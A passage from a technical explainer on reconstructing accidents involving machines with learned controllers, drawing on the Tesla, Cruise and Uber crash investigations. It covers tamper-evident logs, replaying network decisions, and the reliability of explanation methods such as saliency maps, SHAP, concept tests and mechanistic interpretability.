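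By June 2025 the two sides agreed on much of what the car had done. It had detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked car, but gave no audible warning and never applied its emergency brakes. Autopilot aborted about 1.65 seconds before the impact without indicating a cause. The same court's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that the parties still disputed whether the driver had disabled emergency braking by pressing the accelerator. The data also could not determine how much of the blame belonged to the driver, who admitted he wasn't looking at the road.

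A jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla in August 2025. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that Judge Bloom had refused to overturn it, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in July. Investigators can answer a simpler question, such as whether the driver overrode the system, almost entirely from a log. In another fatal Tesla crash, in Texas, federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

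### Checking that nobody has altered it

The investigator's own hash protects the data only from the moment she copies them. To protect them earlier, the truck can build a hash chain, in which the fingerprint of each entry also depends on the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is the i-th entry, h(i) is its fingerprint, and H is a public hash function. The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0). With invented fingerprints, cut to four characters, three entries from the accident might look like this:

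| Entry | Content | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score 0.31, no brake command | 7c1e |
| 2 | Score 0.30, no brake command | a94b |
| 3 | Score 0.80, brake command | 20f7 |

Suppose somebody changes the score in entry 2 to 0.80. The investigator recalculates the entry's fingerprint from 7c1e and the new content, gets 5d03 instead of a94b, and knows that something is wrong from entry 2 onwards. If the forger also replaces a94b with 5d03, entry 3 no longer matches, so he would have to recalculate every later fingerprint as well.

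A forger can alter an entry and recalculate the fingerprints that follow, because the hash function H is public and a laptop can recalculate a day's entries in seconds. The chain alone therefore catches only a careless forger. It gives much stronger protection if the truck has already sent the final fingerprint, 20f7, to a computer the forger does not control, because the rewritten chain will end in a different fingerprint.

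Deleting the end of the log is even easier. If somebody removes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still match their fingerprints, and nothing in the file shows that a third entry existed. The last entries are also the most valuable, because the truck usually stops soon after an accident. An outside copy of entry 3's fingerprint, 20f7, exposes the deletion because no remaining entry has that fingerprint. If the truck sends one fingerprint a minute, someone can still delete up to a minute of entries unnoticed, so it should also send one as soon as a collision trigger fires.

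Sending the fingerprint to the manufacturer's own server offers little protection against the manufacturer, so the warehouse company or the notified body would be a better recipient. A fingerprint is only 32 bytes and reveals nothing useful about the images.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described an additional safeguard. The machine protects each entry with a secret key, then derives a new key from it and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over at noon gets only the noon key and cannot forge entries from the morning. However, somebody has to keep the first key to check the log, and whoever has it can forge everything.

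If each entry in a hash chain contains only the hash of its image, the company can also delete the image for privacy without breaking the chain. But even a perfect chain proves only that the data have not changed since the truck recorded them, so images blurred by a smeared lens would still pass verification.

### Checking that nothing is missing

Numbered entries make gaps easy to find. At 15 images a second, a 14-second clip should contain 210 images. If it has 204, the investigator can use the numbers to identify the six that are missing. It is harder to tell whether the recording continued long enough.

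On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from the company Cruise. The Cruise car ran her over and stopped. Its detection system did not register that she was underneath, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres.

Within minutes of the accident, Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan's role but ended before the dragging. A 45-second video from nine cameras was available at 2:14 the next morning, but the company's system did not notify anyone until 6:28. In the meantime, the communications team had drafted a statement for reporters that the car stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian. These times come from a report by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to review its response. Cruise (2024) filed the report with a Californian regulator.

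The short clip was as long as the recording the new UN rules require around a trigger. A recording of fixed length can therefore stop while the machine is still injuring someone. A forklift that lifts, reverses or pulls aside after a collision should keep recording until someone has checked the area around it and switched the forklift off.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October. Cruise planned to play the long video without commentary, but in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly. Nobody pointed out the dragging. Cruise also left it out of its written report to the federal road safety regulator that day. It sent the regulator the full video but did not correct the omission in its next report, ten days after the accident. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a legal scholar,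 notes that the 30-day report mentioned the dragging.

In November 2024 Cruise admitted to providing a false record and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California reported in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The charge included an intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and its owner, General Motors, had found no proof that staff meant to mislead regulators. Smith observed that the firm's report contained almost nothing about dealings between the two companies. The admission probably deserves more weight than the firm's finding, although companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial.

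The full video showed the order of events on the road, including that the Nissan hit the pedestrian first, but not what the officials had seen. Quinn Emanuel reported that an internal forensic review could not determine which video Cruise had shown to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The company's incident database recorded who had opened the database, but not which photographs they had viewed. An investigator can avoid this kind of dispute by accepting only files, not screenings, and by having both sides sign a list of each file's length and hash.

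### Aligning the clocks and confirming the version

The truck, the warehouse's security cameras and the manufacturer's server each have their own clock. To align two of them, the investigator looks for an event that both recorded. Suppose the truck logged its brake command at 14:03:09.4 and a security camera recorded the brake light coming on at 14:05:01.9. The camera's clock is then about 112.5 seconds ahead of the truck's, ignoring the short delay between the command and the light. A second shared event, an hour earlier, would show whether one clock runs faster than the other. At 2 metres per second, an alignment error of a tenth of a second shifts the truck's reconstructed position by 20 centimetres.

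She also needs to know which moment each timestamp records. If the truck timestamps an image when the network finishes processing it, and processing takes 0.15 seconds, the image shows where the worker was 0.15 seconds before the recorded time.

The most detailed public timeline of this kind covers a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at about 70 km/h killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The operator behind the wheel was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct how the software classified the woman and predicted her path.

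| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
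| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software did not use the object's earlier positions, so it never detected that the pedestrian was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency. It then withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in out of concern about false alarms. By then, even the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent the collision, so the car, as designed, sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown.

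The log showed that the sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact and that the system had reported no faults. The investigators could check part of the log against recorders that Volvo had built into the car, and the data on the car's motion matched. But the classifications came only from Uber's system, and the investigators relied on Uber to play back the sensor data.

The software planned the slowdown 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. Because of a slight communication delay, the investigators could not tell whether the car had begun to slow down before she took over. This made little difference in Tempe, but in another accident it could matter whether the machine or its operator acted first.

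NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the software version, 2018.071.3p1, and the date of the last sensor calibration, five days before the crash. It also confirms that the rest of Uber's fleet of these cars ran the same system. For the forklift, the investigator can check the weights by their hash, as an assessor would. She has to check the braking threshold, the camera calibration and any filter settings the same way, because a technician can change these without changing the weights.

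### Replaying the inputs

The crouching worker was in view for 2.4 seconds before standing up, so the truck should have 36 images from that time. The investigator runs them through version 4.2 and compares each new score with the logged one. If all 36 are again near 0.3, she can be fairly confident that the network missed the worker and that nobody invented the scores. If the replay gives 0.8, the version is wrong, something is missing from the inputs, or somebody has altered the log.

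A replay can also fail without any wrongdoing, for example because internal state is missing. Many controllers keep information from earlier images to follow a moving object, and their output depends on it. In Tempe, the software classified the woman as a bicycle both 2.6 and 2.5 seconds before the impact, but it predicted a stationary object the first time and a moving one the second. The second prediction used her earlier position. A replay starting at 2.5 seconds would have lacked that position and could have predicted a different path. The investigator therefore needs either a saved copy of the internal state or enough earlier images to rebuild it.

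Dropped images cause a similar problem. Suppose a later version of the forklift software brakes only when three of the last five images score at least 0.5, and the scores are 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6. The truck brakes on the fifth image. If the recorder lost the third image, the replay has only two high scores and does not brake. A busy processor can also skip images that the recorder saved, and the replay then detects a person in an image that the truck's network never processed. To prevent both errors, the log has to list which images the network used.

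Different hardware can change the result even if the inputs are complete. As in training, rounding makes a total depend on the order of the additions, and two processors may add the same numbers in different orders.

The differences in a detection score are usually tiny, but they can change the decision when the score is close to a threshold. Just below 0.5, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00000003 apart. If the braking threshold is 0.5, a truck that calculates exactly 0.5 brakes, but a workstation whose result is one step lower, 0.49999997, will show no braking.

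Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) measured such differences in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*. They ran the same image networks on the same inputs on 75 computer platforms. The results differed between platforms, and sometimes between runs on the same platform. On graphics processors, the main cause was that the software chose between several methods of calculation while running.

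The number of inputs a computer processes together can also change the result. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a language model the same prompt 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off. They got 80 different texts, mainly because the order of the additions depended on how many requests the server was handling. After they rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. An investigator who replays images in groups of 64 to save time may get different results from the truck's if the truck processed them one by one.

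For most accidents, these differences are too small to matter. Suppose, for illustration, that one image in 1,000 scores between 0.49 and 0.51, spread evenly, and the replay shifts scores by up to 0.00001. About one image in a million, or one every 18.5 hours of driving, is then close enough to 0.5 for the decision to change. If the next image restores the correct decision, the truck brakes a fifteenth of a second late and travels 13 centimetres further. The crouching worker's score of 0.3 is far from the threshold. But in software like Uber's, which discarded an object's history when its classification changed, a tiny difference could have a much larger effect.

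The investigator should therefore decide how much variation she will accept, then run the replay perhaps a hundred times on the same type of processor as the forklift's. A network that uses 8-bit whole numbers, as the forklift's does, is easier to replay because whole-number addition gives the same total in any order, so only the remaining steps with fractions can vary.

### Changing one input at a time

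Once the replay reproduces the miss, the investigator can test what would have prevented it. She might start by lowering the braking threshold from 0.5 to 0.25. The truck would then have braked with the worker six metres away and stopped after about 1.7 metres. But she also has to replay a normal working day with the lower threshold, because it might make the truck stop 300 times for boxes and coats.

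Next, she changes the picture. An image editor can turn the worker's vest orange and leave everything else as it was, or put a standing person in the same vest in her place. Suppose the scores are as follows (again invented):

| | Vest that matches the shelving | Orange vest |
|---|---|---|
| Crouching | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Standing | 0.8 | 0.95 |

Either change by itself would have made the truck brake. Naming just the vest or just the posture as the cause would be misleading, because the network failed only when the two were combined. If she had tested the vest alone, she might have recommended orange vests and never discovered that posture mattered.

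Editing can itself affect the score, since a repainted vest may have slightly unnatural edges. She can check this by repainting the vest in its original colour. If the score moves from 0.3 to 0.6, the editing is affecting it, and she cannot trust the other results. Restaging the scene in the same aisle with a real orange vest is better, though the light won't match exactly.

The investigator should also keep to changes that can actually happen in the warehouse. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2018) proposed explaining a decision by the smallest change to the input that would have altered it. For a loan application, that might be a slightly higher income, but for an image it is often a faint pattern of noise that no human would notice. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy et al., 2014) showed that such patterns can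 completely change a network's answer. Such a pattern would move the worker's score above 0.5, but it would not help anybody make the warehouse safer.

A recording is also limited to what the camera captured on the path the truck actually took. If the altered truck brakes at six metres, all later images should be from further back, and those images don't exist. For a simple stop, the investigator can calculate the rest from the speed and the braking rate. If the truck might have steered around the worker, she needs a simulation.

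The Tempe investigation included both kinds of test. Volvo simulated what its emergency braking would have done if Uber had not switched it off during automated driving, using 20 variations of how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 16 km/h before impact in the other three. This is good evidence that switching off the system removed a useful protection. But Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, so the real system might have done worse.

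Uber reran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version correctly classified the woman when she was about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started to brake more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber had made many changes at once, so the result does not show which of them mattered. Its engineers had also known about this crash for months while they worked on the software, so a good result on this one case is weak evidence of how the car would have handled a different pedestrian.

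The investigators also tested what the operator could have seen. In the car's video, the woman becomes visible only about 2 seconds before the impact. Four nights later, a police officer driving slowly at the site could make out a colleague in similar dark clothing from 194 metres away. Knowing where to look surely helped him, but the difference is far too large for that alone to explain it. A dark image from the forklift is therefore not proof that a person in the aisle was hard to see.

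### The ethical black box

The accidents in Tempe, San Francisco and Key Largo all involved road vehicles. As of 2026, no authority appears to have published a comparable reconstruction for an industrial machine with a learned controller. Research on robots that work near people fills a little of this gap.

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously record what the robot sensed and its relevant internal states. They call it ethical because they consider such a record essential for holding anyone responsible when a robot hurts somebody. In 2022 they and two colleagues published a draft open standard for social robots, such as those that help people at home. The recorder can be a separate device or a software module. A separate device would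 be safer for the forklift, because a module on the same computer may stop recording when the controller crashes.

A recorder is useful only if investigators can work with it, so the researchers designed mock accidents to test it. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle, Webb and colleagues, 2021) describes the approach, in which volunteers play the injured person, the witnesses and the investigators. The investigators combine the robot's data with interviews. In one of Winfield's scenarios, an older woman lives alone with an assistance robot. A neighbour finds her on the floor while the robot wanders about, although it should have called for help. The data can show whether the robot registered that she had stopped moving. The interviews may reveal something it never recorded, such as a relative having moved its charging station.

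A mock accident has an advantage over a real one because the organisers know the cause and can check whether the investigators got it right. But volunteers have no lawyers and nothing to lose, so these exercises cannot test what happens when a company holds the only copy of the data or prefers to show a shorter video. They also give little evidence of how often investigators would identify a network's missed detection. To measure that, the organisers would have to stage many accidents in which the robot's own record contains no sign of a person.

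### Why a replay gives no general reason

If the replay of the forklift accident succeeds, the investigator knows that version 4.2 gives these 36 images a score of about 0.3. That settles whether the network missed the worker, and it rules out a stuck valve, a lost image or a forged log. But because the 36 images are nearly identical, the manufacturer still can't tell from the replay which other people the truck will miss, and the warehouse can't tell whether it can let the other trucks back into the aisles tomorrow.

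The edited images show that the vest and the posture both mattered in this scene, but not whether they would matter in another aisle or under brighter lamps. To find out, she could stage 200 new scenes with crouching people in matching vests. If the network misses the person in 160 of them, she has found a general weakness, and the manufacturer can warn its customers. She still would not know what the network responds to. It might need a visible outline between the person and the background. If so, it would also miss someone in a white coat against a white wall, a case her 200 scenes did not include.

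The investigators in Tempe could trace part of what went wrong to a rule engineers had written, which made the software ignore an object's earlier positions after each reclassification. Anyone who read the rule could work out that the software would also mispredict other objects whose classification kept changing. Uber changed the rule. The log also recorded each time the classifier switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, but it contained no comparable rule from which the investigators could work out why it switched.

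## Testing whether an explanation reports what the network computed

An explanation is supposed to give the general reason for a score, which a replay cannot do. Software can produce an explanation in seconds, usually by colouring the parts of the image that supposedly mattered most. Checking whether those parts determined the score takes longer, and several popular methods have done badly when researchers tested them.

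### What each user needs

The forklift's developers want to know what to change. They have the weights and plenty of time, and if they follow a wrong lead, they lose a few days to retraining. An assessor wants a general statement before the truck goes on sale, for example that the network responds to people and not to the floor they stand on. The investigator asks about a single past decision and may have to defend her answer in court. A remote supervisor has about two seconds to decide whether to press the stop button.

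EASA separates the supervisor's needs from everyone else's. Its March 2024 concept paper, which preceded the proposed rules in NPA 2025-07, lists engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators as needing deep insight into the model, while end users need understandable information on how the system reached its result. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) divides EASA's audiences into three, with a separate group for the people who govern and maintain the system after operation.

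Under the concept paper, a manufacturer lists everyone besides the end users who needs explanations, describes what they need and names the methods that will provide it. The explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. The last goal is very hard to meet because it requires evidence about everything the network might do. For image networks, EASA mentions heatmaps and pictures of what individual filters respond to, but only as examples, because it considers the methods still under research.

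Explanations for end users should be understandable, relevant, timely, valid and at the right level of detail. EASA wants them short when time is critical, which rules out showing the supervisor a heatmap when the truck is 2.4 seconds from a worker. According to 120magl, the proposed rules cover this kind of explanation under DS.AI.170, a provision on human-centred design. EASA told Halldale that such explanations help operators understand the system's limitations and intervene safely.

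The concept paper requires no explanation for an end user if nobody can override the machine in operation, because the machine then has no end user. EASA still expects its guidance for engineers, authorities and investigators to apply at every level of automation, and the demands are stricter for more critical systems. For a driverless forklift, most people who need an explanation will therefore read it at a desk, where they have time to test it.

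The concept paper also specifies the data that explanations depend on. The system has to indicate the level of confidence in its output, monitor whether its inputs stay within the approved operating conditions, and record the results of that monitoring. Recording starts automatically, no later than the system itself, and continues while the system operates. The records must let people reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, and the manufacturer has to supply tools that convert them into a readable form. The three uses EASA names for the records are monitoring by the company that operates the system, continuing assessment by the manufacturer, and accident investigation.

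An engineer who has the exact image and the network's weights can compute an explanation of a decision years later, using a better method than the manufacturer had at the time. The forklift therefore does not have to store an explanation for every decision. If only compressed video is available, the explanation may describe a score that the forklift never produced, because compression changes the network's input.

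### Criteria for audit use

*Explainable AI* (2026) proposes using explanations as certification evidence and compares them to structural inspection. Test results show how well a model did in the past, and an explanation would show why. The comparison sets a useful standard. Inspectors know from trials on deliberately cracked welds how often ultrasound misses a crack, and explanation methods need a similar track record. The paper also proposes checking explanations against physical laws. That could work for a model of airflow, but no conservation law determines which pixels make up a kneeling person.

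An explanation that an assessor relies on should be faithful, stable, dependable in rare cases and specific enough to be proved wrong.

The usual test of faithfulness is to cover the parts of the image that the explanation marks as important and see whether the score falls. Suppose the network gives a standing worker a score of 0.80. Covering the tenth of the image that the heatmap marks as most important lowers the score to 0.35, while covering a random tenth lowers it to 0.74 on average. (These figures, like all those for the forklift, are illustrative.) This shows that the heatmap marks areas that affect the score. If covering either tenth had lowered the score to 0.74, the heatmap would be no better than a random choice, even if it looked convincing.

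*Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (2026) defines stability as an explanation's resilience to small changes in the input. An assessor can check this simply with the 36 nearly identical images from the accident. If the heatmap jumps from the vest to the floor between two images while the score stays at 0.3, the explanation method is probably at fault. If the score jumps too, the heatmap may accurately reflect an unstable network, so the assessor has to look at both the heatmap and the score.

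Averages can hide failures in rare cases, as they do in detection. A method might pass the covering test on 97 per cent of 4,000 images yet fail on all 12 that show somebody crouching in a matching vest. An investigator is most likely to ask about those images, so the manufacturer should report the results for such groups separately.

Almost any heatmap would seem to support the claim that "the network attends to human features", which makes the claim hard to refute. An assessor can refute a more specific claim in an afternoon, such as "painting the floor grey changes the score by less than 0.05 in at least 95 of these 100 images". In *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argued that the field relied too much on appealing pictures and intuition, and too little on falsifiable hypotheses.

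EASA's guidance includes an objective on the validity of explanations, EXP-17. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies it to AI agents that direct air traffic in a simulation of UK airspace. The agents display their plans for human experts to assess. A plan is testable because anyone can compare it with the instructions the agent gives later. The experts' approval is weaker evidence than this comparison, because the agent may have reached a sensible plan through reasoning that nobody saw. The forklift's detector makes no plans, so an assessor has to test its explanations against the network directly.

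### Gradient maps and integrated gradients

A gradient map records how much the score would change if each number in the image rose slightly on its own. A 640 by 640 pixel image in three colours has 1,228,800 such numbers. One backward pass through the network computes all of these changes, using nearly the same calculation as training. The software then colours the pixels with the largest values in the map.

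These maps take little compute, but a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, which can be misleading once a feature has had its full effect. Suppose the score rises with the contrast between a person and the background until the contrast reaches 1, and then stays at 0.9. For someone with a contrast of 2, a slight change in contrast doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero. The map would show contrast as irrelevant, even though the score would be zero without it.

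Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to fix this. The method starts from a neutral image x′, called the baseline, which is often plain black. It moves in small steps to the real image x, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the total change:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the score, i is one number in the image, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. In the contrast example, the gradient is 0.9 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and zero over the second. Its average is 0.45, and multiplying by 2 gives 0.9, the entire score. In general, the attributions add up to the real image's score minus the baseline's.

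The choice of baseline also affects which pixels get credit. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so a worker's black trousers get no credit even if the network depends on them. A grey baseline gives the trousers some credit but gives none to pixels of that same grey. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) compared several baselines in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* and found none that avoids such effects entirely.

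### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the widely used SHAP software on them, described in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. For an image, the players are regions and the payoff is the network's score. The value of region i is

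φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of regions other than i. There are n regions, |S| is the number in the group, and v(S) is the score when only the regions in S are visible. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the regions in S come before i in a random order. The second is the gain in score from uncovering i once those regions are visible. The Shapley value is therefore the average gain from uncovering i when the regions are uncovered in random order.

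In an image of a worker, region A covers her head and shoulders and region B covers her legs. An engineer hides a region by painting it grey, then repeats the experiment using a blurred copy of the original pixels instead of grey.

| Visible regions | Score with grey filling | Score with blurred filling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| A only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B only | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

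With grey filling, uncovering A adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.80 if it comes after B, an average of 0.6. Uncovering B adds nothing if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes after A, an average of 0.2. With blurred filling, A adds 0.20 and B adds 0.40 in either order, so A gets 0.2 and B gets 0.4. The ranking reverses even though the network and image are the same and both calculations are correct. A manufacturer that saw only the first result would worry about workers whose heads are hidden behind a pallet, while one that saw only the second would worry about workers whose legs are hidden.

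For any given table of scores, Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, such as equal credit for regions with equal effects. But the scores depend on how the hidden regions are filled, which the conditions don't specify. The engineer should choose a filling that matches the question. If the concern is people half hidden by pallets, the engineer should hide regions behind pictures of pallets and fix that choice before seeing any results. The four scores themselves would then be useful too, since they show directly what happens when a pallet hides the legs.

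Reporting all the scores is impossible with many regions. A 7 by 7 grid has 49 regions and about 563 trillion combinations, and scoring them all at 1,000 images a second would take nearly 18,000 years. SHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample. An older method, LIME, fits a simple weighted sum to the network's scores on a sample of partly hidden images and uses the weights as the explanation. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* calls it essential to check how well such a simplified model matches the real one around the input being explained. Without that check, the explanation may describe the simplified model but not the network.

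Attributions computed against an empty aisle also don't explain why the truck failed to brake. If the empty aisle scores 0.05 and the crouching worker scores 0.3, the method divides the difference of 0.25 among the image regions, which accounts only for the evidence the network picked up. To find out why the score fell 0.2 short of the braking threshold, the investigator has to compare the image with one that would have scored higher.

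### Counterfactuals and concepts

A counterfactual explanation, such as the investigator's repainted vest, provides that comparison. Software can search for such edits with an image generator trained on pictures of warehouses, which keeps the edited images realistic.

Anyone with the network's weights can easily test a counterfactual by running the edited image and checking whether the score reaches 0.5. Errors arise when someone describes the edit in words. A generator that turns the vest orange may also sharpen the worker's outline, which would make "the vest was the wrong colour" an incomplete explanation. A decision usually has several counterfactuals, and a manufacturer could report the one that shifts the blame to the warehouse, such as an image with a brighter lamp. An assessor should therefore ask for several, along with edits that did not change the decision.

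Concept-based methods work with ideas that people can name. The best known is TCAV, from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). To test whether matching vests affect the score, the developers collect, say, 100 images of people in matching vests and 100 of people in other clothes. They run them through the network and record the values in one of its middle layers. A simple classifier then finds the direction v in those values that best separates the two groups. For each new image, they calculate how the score changes with a small step in that direction:

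S = ∇F(h) · v

Here h is the layer's values for the image and ∇F(h) is the gradient of the score with respect to them. If S is negative for 170 of 200 images of crouching people, a step towards "matching vest" usually lowers the score. The developers repeat the procedure with random groups of images to see how often such a result arises by chance.

Unlike a heatmap, this gives a general statement about the network in terms an assessor can use. But it only tests concepts that somebody has thought of, such as matching vests. The direction can also represent something else the 100 images share, such as the dim corner where the developers took them. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson and colleagues (2025) found that concept directions could differ between layers, overlap with related concepts and depend on where in the image the concept appeared. A direction learned from people in the centre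 of the picture might therefore not work for someone at the edge of the aisle. They recommend testing for each of these problems, which makes the method slower but more trustworthy.

### Identifying the computation itself

The methods so far mostly probe the network from outside. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what its internal parts compute, much as an engineer might recover the design of an undocumented circuit board.

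Researchers record the values of the neurons for many images and look for patterns that match something recognisable. Single neurons are often a poor guide, because one neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) describes a neuron in an image network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A common remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the values of a layer as a sum of a few patterns from a long list. If one of these patterns appears only when the image contains a human outline, researchers can trace which weights produce it and which later neurons use it. They then switch the pattern off and check whether the score falls as predicted.

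This last step makes the approach attractive for auditing, because a wrong account leads to a wrong prediction. The approach has worked well on small pieces of perception networks. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2021) worked out how one image network detects curves. They then used their account to set the weights of artificial neurons by hand, and these neurons responded much like the learned ones.

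Accounting for a whole network is much harder. The best measurements come from language models. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), researchers at Anthropic replaced parts of a small language model with more readable ones. The replacement chose the same next word as the original about half the time. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reports that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. These results are impressive for research, but they can't support a claim that a model has no unintended behaviour, because the behaviour might be in the part the method doesn't capture.

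A people detector is much smaller than a language model and has only one job, so researchers may be able to account for more of its computation. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for a detector in a certified machine. However, Fel, Lubana, Prince and colleagues (2025) reported in *Archetypal SAE* that autoencoders trained on similar data could produce sharply different lists of patterns for the same vision model, so two assessors could describe the same network in different terms. They obtained more stable lists by tying each pattern to real examples.

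Even a stable account may not be the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu, Portet and Peyrard (2025) trained small networks on simple logical tasks so that they could search for every possible explanation. They found many different circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour, and many interpretations of the same circuit. When diagnosing a fault, an engineer can reasonably accept any account that correctly predicts the effects of changing the network or its input, but claiming that an account predicts these effects is weaker than claiming that it describes what the network computed.

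Bezzecchi and colleagues report that where engineers cannot fully understand a model's internal logic, EASA's aviation guidance already calls for additional safety measures to deal with the remaining risk.

### Does the explanation depend on the network?

An explanation of a trained network should change if somebody destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer, Muelly and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. After each step, they computed new heatmaps and compared them with the originals.

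Plain gradient maps and a related method, Grad-CAM, changed clearly when the network's upper layers were random. Guided backpropagation, which produces especially sharp pictures, gave almost the same map because it was largely tracing the edges in the image. A second test used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they could only memorise. Some methods still produced maps much like those for a properly trained network.

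A forklift maker that used guided backpropagation would have got a crisp outline of the crouching worker. A network with random upper layers would have given nearly the same picture, so an assessor would be wrong to take the outline as proof that the network had recognised her shape.

Binder et al. (2023) criticised the test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They showed that randomising from the output downwards leaves much of the network's earlier processing intact, so some similarity between the maps is to be expected. They also pointed out that the test favours noisy maps, which change more, so a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass easily. The test is therefore useful for rejecting methods that ignore the upper layers, but a pass is weak evidence of faithfulness.

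Mechanistic methods have a similar problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson, Farnik and Aitchison, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights and found patterns with interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. A pattern that people can easily describe may therefore reflect the data more than anything the model learned. Switching the pattern off and measuring the effect is a better test of whether the network uses it than how well somebody can label it.

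### Disagreement and manipulation

Krishna, Han, Gu and colleagues (2022) compared six popular attribution methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. For the same prediction by the same model, the methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, in what order, and even whether a feature raised or lowered the score. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often encountered such disagreements. Most people in a follow-up study either resolved them by arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to.

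*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) offered a partial defence by showing that eight common methods all approximate the network with a simpler function, but over different ranges of inputs. A gradient map describes the effect of tiny changes to the image, while SHAP describes the effect of removing whole regions. Two such methods can disagree and both be right, as in the example with the two fillings. The user should therefore choose the method whose changes resemble those she cares about. For an audit, the manufacturer should name the method and its settings in advance so that it can't try several and file the one that looks best.

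For object detectors, an explanation method whose maps agree better with human expectations can be less faithful to what the network computed. *ODExAI* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao, 2025) compares explanation methods on two standard detectors. With a fast method called G-CAME, the hottest point of the map fell inside the object 96 per cent of the time, against 88 per cent for a slower method, D-CLOSE. But when the researchers tested faithfulness by covering and uncovering the highlighted pixels, D-CLOSE scored 0.863 and G-CAME only 0.549. D-CLOSE took 71 seconds per image instead of half a second, so explaining the 36 images from the accident would take about 43 minutes, which is easily practical for an investigation.

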